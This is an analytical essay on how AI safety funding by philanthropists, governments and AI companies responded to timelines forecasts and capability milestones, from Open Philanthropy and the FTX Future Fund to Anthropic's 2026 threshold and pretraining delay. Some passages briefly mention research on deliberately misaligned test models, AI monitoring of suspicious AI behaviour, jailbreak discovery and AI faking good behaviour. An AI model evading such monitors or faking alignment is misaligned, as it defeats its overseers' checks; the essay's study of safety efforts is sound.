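The cost of safety research may depend on its subject. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs safety experiments on language models, had total spending of 3.3 times its wage bill, according to the overview's figures from tax returns. The ratio was 1.6 at MIRI, which did mainly mathematical work. Computing power is one likely reason for the difference, along with office space and events. If large models make each researcher more expensive to support, safety spending can rise without any change in timelines.

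### Money with nowhere to go

Open Philanthropy may also have had more money for AI safety than it could use. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours (*Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*), Berger said the organisation's longtermist team was "significantly underspending its budget because they don't know where to put the money". Longtermists try to improve the very long-term future, and the team worked on biosecurity as well as AI. Berger ran the other half of the organisation and was explaining why he preferred global health, so he had a reason to stress the problem, but as co-chief executive he would have known whether the team was spending its budget.

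The organisation as a whole wasn't short of funds. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger reported more than $400 million in recommended grants for 2021, much of it for charities that GiveWell had chosen.

Cotra's update supports Berger's account and is more specific. She wrote that, in theory, shorter timelines meant Open Philanthropy should move money to AI from areas such as biosecurity. In practice this changed nothing, because it had already wanted to spend more on AI but lacked the capacity to find and evaluate grants. Her explanation suggests a shortage of people to look for good projects, rather than the shortage of projects suggested by Berger's remark.

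The staffing record fits Cotra's explanation. Dewey had left his job as programme officer by May 2021, when Open Philanthropy began supporting his independent work. Open Philanthropy's *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects 2022* (2022) records a $175,000 renewal of that support. Cotra began making grants in November 2022, and at one point was the only person at Open Philanthropy who focused mainly on funding technical research. The 2021 call avoided part of this problem because staff didn't have to track down each project. Applicants sent in two to five pages, staff reviewed them in two stages, and Open Philanthropy gave out about $15 million. Berger had mentioned in his interview that Cotra hoped to find more people for practical work on current systems, which was the work the call asked for.

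Some smaller funders did run short of money. Bergal reported in *Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund's giving had increased significantly in 2021 and that it had asked larger institutions for help so that it could make every grant it thought good enough. It received $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy and $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. So a small fund could find people worth funding whom a large funder, with more money than it could place, apparently hadn't reached directly.

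This complicates the earlier explanation for Open Philanthropy's weak response to Cotra's forecasts, that it only needed the early probability to exceed some minimum. Even a funder that wants to spend in proportion to the probability won't spend more if its staff are already evaluating as many grants as they can. But it should hire grantmakers more urgently than a funder that only needs the probability to exceed a minimum. Open Philanthropy seems to have been slow to hire, since it had so few people working on technical grants more than two years after GPT-3.

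Cotra expected her new timelines to affect what she said to people more than how much Open Philanthropy spent. She planned to be "more forceful and less sheepish" about urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy.

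## The FTX Future Fund and prizes for changing a funder's forecast

A second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022, while Open Philanthropy lacked the staff to distribute its money. The fund lasted less than nine months. Its money came from a cryptocurrency exchange and disappeared when the exchange collapsed, for reasons unrelated to AI, so the fund is a good test of how far donors' wealth explains safety funding. Shortly before it closed, the fund published the forecast it was using and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change it.

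### Money from a cryptocurrency exchange

Sam Bankman-Fried, who had set out at 20 to make as much money as he could and give it away, founded the exchange FTX and provided most of the Future Fund's money. Nick Beckstead, who had helped write Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals, ran the fund, and MacAskill was on the team. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the team said it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could give up to $1 billion, more than twice Open Philanthropy's total for all causes in 2021.

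By June the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them but only $20 million, less than effective altruism ($34 million) or biological risks ($30 million). More than half of the AI money went through "regrantors", people outside the fund who could each recommend grants from a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars. Another $5 million came from an open call that drew over 1,700 applications. The fund's staff found only one AI grant themselves, worth about $4 million. They had made AI a priority, but other people chose where much of the money went.

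*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund gave $32 million to AI safety by August. It also estimates that funding from all the major donors grew by an average of about $13 million a year, so this one new donor added two and a half years' growth in about six months. According to press reports, FTX and its associates had given or promised over $530 million to AI organisations, but that includes investments in companies.

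FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and Bankman-Fried's fraud came to light. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some university researchers never received their promised money, while others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to, according to ABI's (2023) summary of a Reuters report.

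No AI milestone explains these dates. Safety funding jumped when the fund opened, in a quiet period almost two years after GPT-3. It lost a major donor when the fund collapsed, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. The fund's other causes gained and lost money at the same times, as we would expect if the donor's wealth was responsible.

Bankman-Fried put some of his cryptocurrency fortune into AI safety because he got his ideas about giving from effective altruism, which had treated AI as a priority for years, and because he hired people who already worked on it. Fortune (2022) noted that the fund gave $15 million to Longview, a grantmaker that listed both Beckstead and MacAskill as advisers.

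### What would have changed the fund's mind

On 23 September 2022, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) published three probabilities in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* and offered prize money for changing each one.

| Question | Estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AGI exist by January 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
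| Will AGI exist by January 2100? | 60% | 30% | not offered |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, will loss of control over it cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future? | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

The fund defined AGI as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or AI that changed the world as profoundly as that would. It offered smaller prizes for work that informed it but moved its estimates less than the main prizes required. A panel of superforecasters would check the judging and could recommend a prize of at least $200,000 for an entry that the fund had wrongly passed over.

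The team strongly suspected that it was making at least one of three mistakes: its work on AI was a "misguided sideshow", it should have been giving AI even more attention, or it was concentrating on the wrong parts of the problem. Finding out which would change how it allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". It offered prizes only for large changes in probability because those would have much clearer consequences for its work.

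This is a rare case of a funder announcing in advance that a different forecast would lead to a different budget. The change could go either way, since the fund would have paid $1.5 million for a good argument that its AI grants were largely a waste. But it gave no formula for adjusting the budget. Suppose it had set its AI budget in proportion to the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2043, which is roughly 20% × 15%, or 3%. Moving both numbers to their upper $500,000 thresholds would raise that chance to about 16% and justify five times the budget. Moving both to their lower thresholds would reduce it to 0.7% and cut the budget by about three quarters. The fund's actual thresholds suggest that it expected to carry on much as before while the chance of AGI by 2043 stayed between 10% and 45%.

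The probabilities were also Beckstead's own, and he cautioned that they didn't necessarily represent the views of his team or the fund's donors. One reader asked whether he controlled all the money, because if he didn't, it would make more sense to persuade everyone who controlled it.

AI milestones played a small part in Beckstead's explanation of the 20%. He started from the belief that computers would eventually do whatever brains can do, added Davidson's estimate from the history of AI research, and assumed that hardware and algorithms would keep improving for some decades. From this he got a yearly probability that declined slowly, with each year now about twice as likely as each year near 2100. Spreading his 60% that way gives 19% by 2043, so the published figure follows almost entirely from this curve. Progress in deep learning had impressed him enough that he wouldn't rule out AGI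 within five to ten years, but no argument he had seen for such early dates moved him far from the curve.

A month earlier, Cotra had revised her forecast to slightly over 50% within 20 years, which was already above the fund's upper threshold of 45%. Beckstead knew that her timelines had shortened, and still cited her 2020 report as a more thorough version of his own reasoning about computing power. The two forecasts use slightly different definitions, but the difference is probably too small to explain a gap between 20% and 50%. Beckstead evidently respected Cotra's work and read her update, but kept his own forecast.

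Several readers doubted that anyone could win. Nostalgebraist pointed out that Open Philanthropy had already paid experts to review the reports Beckstead relied on, and that some reviewers had disagreed strongly without any visible effect. In one of those reviews, Robin Hanson had objected that a model as simple as Davidson's was better suited to estimating a median than the small chance of early arrival, which funders most wanted to know. Davidson replied that he had answered every reviewer, and that complaints about false precision didn't show whether his estimate was too high or too low. Another commenter thought three months was too short for people with jobs to work out a new view of AI.

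FTX failed before the December deadline, so nobody found out whether a winning argument would have redirected the fund's money. Beckstead wrote that the prizes would almost certainly never be paid.

### Open Philanthropy's smaller contest

Open Philanthropy (2022) announced a replacement within weeks, saying it wanted to keep testing its arguments about AI. It asked for new considerations about when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in six prizes and accepted anything first posted since the day the Future Fund announced its competition, so people who had already started work could still enter.

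The top prize was $50,000, a thirtieth of what the Future Fund had offered. It was also easier to win without changing anyone's mind. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, explained that the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. They chose these six from 135 submissions:

| Winner | Prize | Direction of the argument |
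|---|---|---|
| Halperin, Mazlish and Chow, on why financial markets don't expect advanced AI within 30 years | $50,000 | Longer timelines |
| Pope, on why evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment | $50,000 | Lower risk |
| Wheaton, on why AI is less than 1% likely to fake good behaviour by default | $37,500 | Lower risk |
| Freitas-Groff, on what comparable past events suggest about an AI takeover | $37,500 | Unclear from the title |
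| Cohen, on why AI trained to imitate people is probably safe | $25,000 | Lower risk |
| Bates, on "dissolving" AI risk by allowing for uncertainty in forecasts | $25,000 | Lower risk |

Yudkowsky, who later accused Open Philanthropy of letting late timelines control its funding, has also complained that all the contest money went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. That is true of at least $187,500 of the $225,000, and no winning title suggests shorter timelines or greater danger. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters were very sceptical about AI, and called the results the best recent challenge to its views.

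Still, the list is weak evidence that the judges were biased. Open Philanthropy had asked people to challenge a worldview that already justified a large AI programme, and most people who think such a programme is mistaken will argue that AI is further off or safer than its supporters believe. Entrants could also have challenged that worldview by arguing that AI would arrive much sooner, but without knowing how many of the 129 losing entries did, we can't tell whether the judges passed over good arguments for alarm or received very few.

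If the winners had persuaded Open Philanthropy, its AI budget should have shrunk. Six months later, it was instead planning to double its spending on catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI. Neither the announcement of the winners nor Berger's long review of 2023 mentions a grant that changed because of an entry, and Berger doesn't list the contest among the reasons for the new plan.

### Less money and shorter timelines

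In the year that Cotra doubled her estimate of the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, Open Philanthropy lost almost half of its available assets, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Much of the loss came from a fall in Meta's share price. A funder that set its AI budget in proportion to both its wealth and that probability would have ended the year with roughly the same AI budget.

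At first the loss affected only one half of the organisation. Open Philanthropy cut its planned donations to GiveWell's charities from $500 million to $350 million, while its grants for AI and other long-term risks grew. The size of the donors' fortune had never been the main limit on those grants.

FTX's failure changed that. On 10 November, Karnofsky announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022) that he was pausing most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and growing the effective altruism community. He expected many projects that FTX had been supporting to apply for funding, he had less capital available, and the community's growth was already pushing up spending. None of these reasons concerned when advanced AI would arrive. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the pause.

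Staff then ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months to decide on a higher standard. Karnofsky (2023) estimated in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that about 55% of that money would have met it. He based the annual budget on what would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, spending about 8% of the starting capital each year would use it up in 20 years, and spending 5.5% would use it up in 50. Actual spending was probably around 4%, since it could roughly double before reaching the 20-year pace.

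A reader asked why a funder whose staff had shortened their timelines wasn't planning to spend its AI money in five to ten years. Karnofsky answered that even a median timeline well under 20 years wouldn't clearly justify spending it all within 20. He wanted money in reserve for a "crunch time" when transformative AI was close and it was easier to see what would help. He thought even a 10–25% chance that transformative AI would arrive later was some reason to save. He would have spent faster if the grants just below the new standard had looked good enough, but they didn't.

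Cook, co-author of the 2022 model of optimal spending, agreed that a reserve was valuable. But with Cotra's median forecast of 2040, the model's optimal rate was at least 8% a year, and higher if the funder expected a final rush. The reserve is therefore a poor justification for spending 4%. Karnofsky's judgment that the next-best grants weren't worth making is a better one. By that reasoning, the supply of good projects again limited spending more than the forecast did.

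The loss of FTX's money eventually became a reason for Open Philanthropy to spend more. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, admits that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars and had lowered its own standards as a result. It had also helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an events venue near Oxford, which it later asked the owner to sell. When the Future Fund collapsed, the total that Open Philanthropy expected philanthropists to spend on catastrophic risks fell by more than half. Berger's rule of thumb is that if a field loses half its funding, the next dollar does twice as much good. By that rule, the collapse more than doubled the value of grants from the remaining funders.

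Berger also cites AI progress, but he describes it as a change in his own view. He had come to expect more transformative results from AI, while some colleagues were less surprised because they had already assumed a high probability of such breakthroughs. The plan to double spending was therefore a response to both a changed forecast and another donor's ruin, and he doesn't say how much each contributed. Spending was slow to rise. Grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the staff who made them only doubled, so most of the expansion in 2023 went into hiring.

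Berger thought that Open Philanthropy's own losses should reduce its spending on global health more than its spending on catastrophic risks. Many global health grants are about equally cost-effective, so a slightly higher standard rules out a lot of them at once, whereas the best grants for catastrophic risks easily exceed it. By the same logic, a donor who gets richer should give a larger share to global health, so growing wealth is an even worse explanation than it first appeared for the rise in AI's share of Open Philanthropy's grants by 2025.

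## Governments and AI companies since ChatGPT

Philanthropists had been funding AI safety for years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within eight months, the British government had set aside £100 million for an AI taskforce, and OpenAI had promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. The timing makes both look like direct responses to ChatGPT. Ministers' stated reasons support that explanation for the taskforce, but OpenAI cited a forecast as the reason for its commitment.

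### Britain's £100 million

The UK government first announced its taskforce in a foreign and defence policy review in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. It announced the funding on 24 April, in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The taskforce would work on foundation models, AI systems that can do many different tasks because they are trained on huge amounts of varied data. The government's examples were ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which were both already in public use.

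Ministers gave mostly economic reasons. They wanted Britain to have its own capability in these models and to see them adopted across public services and the economy. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, mentioned growth, better-paid jobs, healthcare and security. The announcement included forecasts, such as a 7% rise in world GDP over ten years, but they were about the effects of adopting a kind of AI that already existed. Nobody mentioned AGI, how likely it was to arrive by any date, or the danger of losing control of it.

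The £100 million (about $125 million) was well over twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year, but not all of it was safety investment. The government planned to spend it on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, did call safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, arguing that businesses and the public would then trust AI enough to adopt it.

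The emphasis had shifted by the time the UK government named the tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce. The government was preparing to host the first global summit on AI safety, and Sunak said that "we owe it to our children and our grandchildren" to make sure AI develops safely, a reason that could fit almost any timeline for AI progress. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

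On the public evidence, this was a direct response, more likely to ChatGPT than to GPT-4, because officials must have been drafting the March review before GPT-4 came out. The arguments about jobs and productivity would have been just as good if every minister had privately expected AGI in 2080. Some officials may have had shorter timelines in mind, and they would not have said so in a press release meant to encourage business. But nothing ministers said in these announcements suggests that they released the money because a forecast had changed.

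### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

OpenAI gave the forecast behind its promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). It wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, seemed far off but "could arrive this decade", and gave no probability. In a footnote, OpenAI said it was very uncertain how fast the technology would develop over the next few years, so it had chosen the harder target of aligning superintelligence instead of AGI.

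OpenAI's methods for making models behave well relied on people judging what the models did. OpenAI expected those methods to fail for systems much smarter than people, because people couldn't reliably judge such systems' work. The new team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it on a vast amount of computing power. To check whether it could trust that system, the team would use AI to help evaluate other AI, search automatically for bad behaviour and its causes inside the network, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the work. They wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years, by mid-2027.

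Like Karnofsky in 2016, OpenAI acted on the possibility that the technology would come early, without claiming that this was likely. But Karnofsky was planning for the next 20 years and could pay for professors and doctoral students. Someone who started a doctorate in 2023 might not finish before OpenAI's deadline. OpenAI mostly redeployed people it already had. Leike said that most of its previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

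So the stated reasons fit anticipation, although this was hardly field-building. Existing systems also played a part, since OpenAI thought researchers could use them to study many of the problems by experiment. OpenAI didn't say whether ChatGPT or GPT-4 had changed its forecast, so those releases may also have prompted the effort in that way. At least one contributor to the announcement, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had been thinking about AI forecasts before ChatGPT. He had worked at the FTX Future Fund, which in September 2022 offered prizes for changing its probabilities.

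Leike called the pledge "the largest investment in alignment ever made" and thought it probably exceeded everything humanity had spent on alignment research until then. OpenAI put no dollar figure on it. The pledge covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date", for use over the next four years, so it didn't commit OpenAI to spend more on safety as its models became more powerful. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its July 2023 capacity for the whole period and its total capacity had doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen from 20% to 2.5% by the start of the fourth year.

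OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept even this promise. Half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never gave the team the computing power. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its four-year plan.

Competition for chips within OpenAI is a more likely reason for cutting the team's resources than a change in forecasts. There is no sign that the company had come to expect superintelligence later. The same chips could train the next model or serve ChatGPT's users, and the better ChatGPT did, the more OpenAI gave up by assigning them to safety researchers. If so, a milestone made safety work harder to fund at the company that produced it. Outside philanthropists don't face this problem; Open Philanthropy, for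 example, had no product that needed the money it gave to Berkeley.

### Deciding in advance what will trigger a response

A safety framework ties an AI company's safeguards to what its models can do. The company describes in advance which abilities would be dangerous, how it will test for them, and what safeguards it will require once a model has them. For example, if a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the company might have to block more requests and guard the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it. Anthropic published the first prominent framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own.

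These rules combine anticipation with a response to milestones. The company thinks about the danger before it exists, but postpones much of the spending until a model reaches the threshold. In principle the company doesn't need timelines, because the safeguards take effect whether a model reaches the threshold in 2027 or 2047.

Safeguards take time to build, so a company that waits for a test result before starting on them may finish too late. Suppose AI starts doubling the speed of AI research, benchmarks show this three months later, and better security takes another six months to install. The company then goes nine months without the security it needs, and in that time makes as much progress as it once would have in 18. Supporters of early field-building made the same objection to waiting for a warning, though they had decades in mind rather than months.

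Anthropic sets some dated safety goals before it expects to need them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one from February 2026. The company already paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, but it expected that it might later face attackers more sophisticated than those outsiders could imitate, including state-backed ones. It therefore aimed to build an internal method by January 2027 that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders combined, and it finished in October 2026. This was anticipatory safety investment, although the lead time was less than a year.

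### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic also included expected progress in its threshold for automated research, which Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest extended period of progress it has seen without much help from AI. For the second, automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

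The sequence of events in 2026 was:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that AI research has accelerated by less than a factor of two |
| 2 November | In an amended share prospectus, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes two reports on acceleration at Anthropic |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold |
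| 10 November | In a second amendment, Anthropic states that it has met the threshold |

Anthropic based its 10 November statement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. This is consistent with its judgment the day before, which covered only one model.

METR's evidence mostly concerned progress that had already happened. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current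 acceleration to help from AI, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. It is also weak evidence about untidy work with no clear right answer. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The reason is sensible, but the removal leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgment. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

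Even people with access to the evidence couldn't agree on whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the unpublished version of the August report implied an acceleration of 1.97, so "less than a factor of two" was accurate, but only just. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had met the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's range is too wide for a figure of 1.97 to settle whether the true acceleration is above two. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2017 that people would always be able to dispute what an AI result meant, and precise thresholds haven't entirely prevented such disputes.

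Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though she did not work on the assessment or see the removed evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also explains why a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds.

If computing power grows at its usual rate, overall progress can double only if training methods improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In her simple model the two matter equally:

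Speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour × speed-up in experimental computing)

If experimental computing does not speed up, labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her figure, but such reports deserve caution. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and crude questions.

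Because the measurements were so uncertain, the word "expect" mattered. It allowed Anthropic to accept that it had met the threshold without first proving that current models had doubled the pace. In that sense Anthropic acted on a forecast, but it based the forecast partly on progress it had already seen. The statement therefore fits a forecast-mediated response better than pure anticipation. That progress was mostly internal, unlike AlphaGo's match or the release of ChatGPT.

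METR's reports may also have prompted the statement. Anthropic had the right to redact them, so it must have known what they contained before they came out on 5 November. It was also preparing to sell shares, which gives a company legal reasons to disclose risks early. By relying on future models, it could do so without declaring that a model already on sale had crossed the line. Outsiders can't weigh these motives against the forecast because the forecasts for future models were among the removed evidence, whereas Karnofsky published a probability and a date in 2016.

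It is also unclear how much safety investment followed. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy includes plans to record all critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, pursue ambitious security research, and test alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic declined to commit to following them alone.

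### A six-week delay

Anthropic made a clearer commitment on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company had decided that its alignment and security were not yet good enough for the next generation of models, and wanted time to improve both. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had acted "proactively" and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the delay.

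Amodei announced other measures in the same essay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up with development. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Reassigning researchers is a direct investment in safety and may matter more than the pause.

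In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains the general case for slowing down. He wrote that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain" and that everything was happening faster. He thought AI couldn't yet build its own successors without human help but might soon be able to, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it. Observed progress made the problem urgent, but the danger he wanted to prepare for was still to come. The essay's main argument doesn't mention a changed date for AGI, so the delay fits anticipation best, though recent progress helped decide when Anthropic acted.

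Amodei is also a poor example of someone who became concerned about AI risk because of ChatGPT. He had been working on it since 2016, when he was advising Karnofsky. Preparing at that time meant giving researchers years to build a field, but by late 2026 he was trying to gain weeks of preparation time.

Those weeks may not postpone dangerous AI by much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very powerful AI within a few years, ran the delay through its model of AI progress. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived only two to three days later (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), though Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can still develop better methods for the model it trains in January.

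Another of Amodei's measures does better in the same model. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help with capabilities research. Doing this with every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants legislation to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These estimates are medians from very wide distributions. The group wants a much longer pause, negotiated internationally if possible, so it had little reason to exaggerate what Anthropic's smaller steps would achieve.

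Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things, since a competitor could release its next model six weeks further ahead of Anthropic's even if Anthropic's research had barely slowed. Anthropic delayed the run mainly to improve its defences before training a more capable model. If the improvements take six weeks, they will be ready when training starts, even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days. Anthropic hasn't published a standard that would let outsiders check in January whether the improvements are ready.

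## The reasons given in grant write-ups and strategy documents

Philanthropists have explained their AI safety decisions far more often than AI companies have. Their grant pages, annual plans, letters and calls for applications span ten years, and sorting the reasons in them gives a rough check on the individual cases. But they wrote most of these documents to attract applicants, reassure donors or answer critics, and they had motives for leaving some reasons out.

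### How much funders wrote down

The early cause reviews followed a template. GiveWell's 2015 review of AI opens by answering three questions: what the problem is, what a philanthropist could do about it, and who else is working on it. Because of the third question, reviewers had to discuss how neglected a cause was even if neglect wasn't what persuaded them. None of the questions is about when the problem will arrive.

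The length of Open Philanthropy's grant pages at first varied with the size of the grant. In 2017 it argued at length for giving OpenAI $30 million and disclosed the personal ties between the two organisations. A month earlier, its *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) had covered a $32,000 grant in two sentences. Pages for small grants stayed brief. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Algorithmic Alignment Group* and *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* reproduce the pages for a $30,000 grant from September 2024 and a $37,000 grant from March 2025. In both, Open Philanthropy described the project and named the focus area. Pages for larger grants became shorter, however. By 2022, the page for a $5.16 million grant to the Center for AI Safety was hardly longer than the earlier one for AI Impacts.

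Grantmakers know some things that never become public. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, lists "special funder access to private information about grantees" among the job's attractions.

In Open Philanthropy's annual plans, Karnofsky described 2016 as a year for increasing grants. For 2017, the organization planned to keep its staff and grantmaking at roughly the same level while it worked out how to compare very different causes. It published that plan in spring 2017, when many AI safety researchers were alarmed about short timelines.

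The Long-Term Future Fund made over 820 grants totaling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. In 2018 and 2019, its managers often wrote several paragraphs about a single grant, including their doubts. Later payout reports described most grants in one line. The successor fund promises quarterly reports that explain a representative selection of grants. Grants that need privacy will appear only in the totals.

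The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes recipients and amounts but rarely explains a particular grant, since its evaluators express their views as numbers. Tallinn, its main donor, has stated his priorities separately, with existential risk from technologies such as AI at the top. For several years up to 2024, he also pledged to give at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. His minimum giving was therefore tied to a market price and did not depend on AI progress or timelines.

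### Five reasons and twelve documents

A simple coding scheme records whether the writer offers any of five reasons for funding AI safety, or for funding more of it now:

- **Milestone:** AI systems have recently become more capable.
- **Timelines:** advanced AI may arrive by some date, or sooner than people thought.
- **Neglect:** too few others fund the work or do it.
- **People:** the recipients are unusually able.
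- **Money:** the budget depends on how much the funder or other donors have, or expect to have.

"Partly" marks a reason that the writer only implies or uses only to support another reason. The table's examples are not a representative sample. They favour well-known statements, and they are few compared with the more than 2,600 grants that Longterm Wiki lists for Coefficient Giving across all its causes.

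| Date | Document | Milestone | Timelines | Neglect | People | Money | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Karnofsky's posts making AI a priority | partly | yes | yes | – | – | "well short of what it productively could be" |
| February 2017 | Open Philanthropy on AI Impacts | – | – | – | – | – | "strategic questions related to potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" |
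| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy on OpenAI | – | yes | – | yes | – | "sooner than expected (within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner)" |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy's plan for dividing its capital | – | partly | yes | – | yes | "largely neglected by other philanthropists" |
| October 2021 | Open Philanthropy's call for alignment proposals | partly | partly | – | – | – | "later this century" |
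| June 2024 | Good Ventures' withdrawal from some causes | – | – | – | – | – | "no longer planning to expand into new causes in the near term" |
| September 2024 | Algorithmic Alignment Group grant, copied by Longterm Wiki | – | – | – | – | – | "falls within our focus area of potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" |
| March 2025 | SecureBio grant, copied by Longterm Wiki | partly | – | – | – | – | "helps to contextualize the capabilities of new AI models" |
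| March 2026 | Berger's annual letter | yes | yes | partly | – | yes | "better AI capabilities were making empirical safety work more tractable" |
| September 2026 | Coefficient Giving on expanding its AI work | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years" |
| September 2026 | Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders | – | partly | yes | – | – | "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns" |
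| 2026 | Launch of the Transformative AI Fund | – | – | yes | – | yes | "a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive" |

Funders cited timelines years before ChatGPT, but only the two long documents from 2026 give AI progress as a full reason in its own right. Four of the five documents with any mark for milestones also have one for timelines. We would expect this overlap if funders treated AI news mainly as evidence about when transformative AI would arrive.

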